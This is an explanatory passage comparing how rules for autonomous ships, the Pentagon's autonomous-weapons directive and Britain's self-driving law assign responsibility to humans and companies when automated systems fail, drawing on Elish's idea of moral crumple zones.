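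The Code defines a MASS as a ship that, "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". Despite the name, a MASS can also be a ship that people steer from shore. Equipment counts as autonomous if its makers designed and verified it to determine "control actions" without human intervention under specified conditions. A control action can be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying it out, the same four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished in 2000.

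The Code uses "agent" more broadly than is usual for AI software, applying it to any human or computer responsible for performing or supervising a control action.

IMO earlier sorted whole ships into four degrees of autonomy: crewed ships with automated processes and decision support, remotely controlled ships with a crew, remotely controlled ships without one, and fully autonomous ships. The Code doesn't use these degrees. Instead, the ship's documents must identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, who or what performs each one, and who supervises it. These arrangements can change during a voyage. A ship might have a crew on the bridge in port, steer itself across open water and be controlled from shore near the coast. In 2012, the US Defense Science Board similarly urged the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy.

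Although the Code lets the division of work vary, it keeps one role fixed. Each ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation "at all times", whether software or a person is steering. The main rules for the master are:

- The master may work from a control centre on land, but should be on the ship if anyone else is aboard.
- Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at a time.
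- A new master should have enough time to understand the situation before taking over.
- The navigation system shouldn't use a voyage plan until the master has approved it.
- The master should have the means to intervene when necessary.

The rules allow only one master to be responsible for a ship at a time, but the Code's chapters don't say how many ships one master may have. They provide for control centres that operate several ships, and for screens that show alerts from more than one. When a centre adds a second ship, the government that approved the arrangement may have to review its original assumptions. A master who could easily handle four ships on a quiet night might struggle if two raised alarms at once.

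The Code applies to cargo ships covered by the first chapter of the main international convention on safety at sea. That chapter generally excludes cargo ships below 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. Saildrone's 20-metre mapping vessel is far too small to qualify, and underwater vehicles don't qualify because they aren't surface ships. The Code also excludes ships that governments own or operate solely for non-commercial service, which could include a large research ship.

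IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels "as far as practicable", but small survey craft otherwise fall under national rules. Britain, for example, added provisions for remotely operated vessels to its workboat safety code in 2023. A survey company working in several countries may therefore need to meet several sets of rules with the same 20-metre boat.

### Who selects the target

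The U.S. Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets by itself after someone activates it, even if an operator is watching and can override it (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

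Unlike other semi-autonomous systems, such a weapon may never hand back to a person. The table compares one with two autonomous weapons.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Category in the directive | Supervision after activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at an aircraft that the pilot chose | The pilot | Semi-autonomous | Often none |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | Software | Autonomous, operator-supervised | A person watches |
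| Munition that circles an area and attacks any radar it recognises | Software | Autonomous | Often none |

The directive classifies these weapons by who decides what to attack. It calls the homing missile semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target before launch, even though the pilot never regains control of the missile and may be unable to stop it. The ship's gun falls into a more autonomous category, although a sailor supervises it throughout. The term "semi-autonomous" therefore doesn't imply that a person continues to supervise the weapon.

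The directive's general standard is that people must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. Developers must go through a demanding review by senior officials unless an exemption applies. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapons System directive* reports that the review takes place before formal development and again before fielding.

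Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against attacks too fast for people to handle. Exempting semi-autonomous weapons creates the same kind of incentive that banks have to add a nominal reviewer. Suppose software proposes 100 targets an hour and an officer has 36 seconds to accept or reject each one. The officer has formally selected every target the weapons attack, even if the officer nearly always accepts the software's choice.

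CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the definition should cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drones and missiles that strike them. This would close a gap if the software could order an attack by itself. But the proposed definition depends on whether the system can act "without further intervention by a human operator", and the officer's 36 seconds would probably count as intervention, which would exclude the software.

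The directive may soon change. The same CSIS paper reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defense secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said in July that the update was pending and that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The deadline was 3 September, but there seem to have been no public reports of a new version by early October.

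Military planning is already moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance approved in April 2026. The guidance outlines a shift from systems where humans initiate actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move people from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but the official was describing the department's practice, which the directive doesn't require.

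The directive also binds only the United States. International forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### A collision after a lost link

Suppose a driverless taxi in Britain reaches roadworks and can't determine whether a worker is waving it through. It tries to contact a remote assistant, but the mobile network has failed. The taxi stops in a live lane, and a van runs into it.

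Under the 2024 Act, the passenger has no responsibility for the driving. Investigators would look at two organisations, which might belong to the same company. The licensed operator would have to show that it detected the failure and responded properly, for example by sending someone to move the taxi. The authorised entity would have to show that the taxi could still travel safely without a link. If the taxi couldn't, the company should not have let it operate where the network was unreliable, or the government should not have authorised it there. An insurer could meanwhile compensate anyone who was hurt, subject to any argument about the van driver's share of the blame.

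A privately owned car with a user-in-charge would prompt that person to take over at the roadworks. If the user took over and then hit the worker, the user would normally be liable as the driver. If the user was asleep, the car would have to handle the situation safely by itself, but the user would lose the protection from prosecution once the period for taking over ended.

Suppose a cargo ship of 3,000 gross tonnage is crossing a busy sea without a crew, and its master is in a control centre on land. Under the Code, connectivity should survive a single failure, but both the main satellite link and the backup fail. At 12 knots, the ship travels about 3.7 kilometres in the next ten minutes.

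The ship should enter a "fallback state", a safe condition its designers defined beforehand, such as slowing down and holding its position. Tests should already have shown that the fallback state works, and the ship must still follow the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions. Suppose the ship's software misjudges the course of a fishing boat and the ship hits it. The master has no contact with the ship and can't prevent the collision, but is responsible under the Code for the ship's safe operation at that moment.

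But under the Code, the master should also have had the means to intervene, and plainly didn't. That suggests the company that designed the link and the government that approved it bear responsibility. The ship should keep records that let investigators reconstruct what the software did, and keep them for at least 30 days. The Code doesn't determine who pays for the damage. Under ordinary maritime law, the fishermen would usually claim against the shipowner.

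If the vessel were a 20-metre survey boat, the same failure might involve no master, depending on the country's rules. The fishermen could be hurt just as badly, because a boat that size can still sink a smaller one.

### Does the blame follow the control?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people tend to blame the human nearest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish thinks the human operator similarly absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots then had to fly by hand in confusing conditions, and much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

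A later crash fits her argument. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. They concluded that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for failing to guard against drivers' inattention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

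The operator was partly to blame, since her job was to watch the road and she could have braked. But Uber had given one person a monitoring task that Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier as nearly impossible, and the company had the power to change it. Elish's argument holds even if the operator was at fault, as long as she receives more of the blame than her share of the control would justify.

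The British Act largely addresses Elish's concern for people who use an authorised self-driving feature. It removes their liability for the driving and makes the company responsible for the vehicle's safety. But the Act wouldn't have protected the driver in Tempe. She was supposed to monitor the car and be ready to intervene, so it wasn't travelling autonomously in the Act's sense. The Act doesn't protect people using ordinary driver assistance either, and there are far more of them. It therefore excludes drivers who must watch a machine that rarely fails, even though their job is harder than that of a user who may read a book.

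| Case | Who is responsible | What they could do during the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance misses a hazard | The driver | Brake or steer, if they notice in time |
| Authorised car misses a hazard | The company | Nothing at that moment, but it designed and tested the system |
| Driverless taxi loses its link | The operator and the authorised company | Send help; otherwise rely on their preparations |
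| Cargo ship loses its link | The master ashore, under the voluntary Code | Try to restore contact; otherwise rely on the ship's fallback |
| Officer approves a wrong target that software proposed | The officer and the commanders | Reject it, if they have the time and information |

The table suggests that it can be fair to hold a person or company responsible for a failure they couldn't control as it happened. A company can't steer its car at the moment of a crash, but it chose the sensors, the tests and the roads. For the same reason, a master who approved a route through an area with poor satellite coverage is partly to blame for what happens there. Elish's concern applies if the owner chose the link, the software and the route, and the master only signed the plan.

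The American directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons, which makes it harder to put all the blame for a badly designed one on a junior operator. This approval process doesn't cover semi-autonomous systems, so the officer with 36 seconds per target has less of this protection. Commanders and operators must use both types of weapon with appropriate care, and an inquiry can more easily establish who approved a strike than whether the software gave that person a fair chance to reject it.

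The remote master is the hardest case, because the Code requires a responsible human whatever the software does. To match that responsibility with authority, it also requires shipping companies to preserve the master's traditional final word on safety. On a conventional ship, a master who refuses to sail into a storm is hard to overrule, because the ship can't easily leave without one. But a company with several qualified masters in the same control room could reassign the voyage within minutes.
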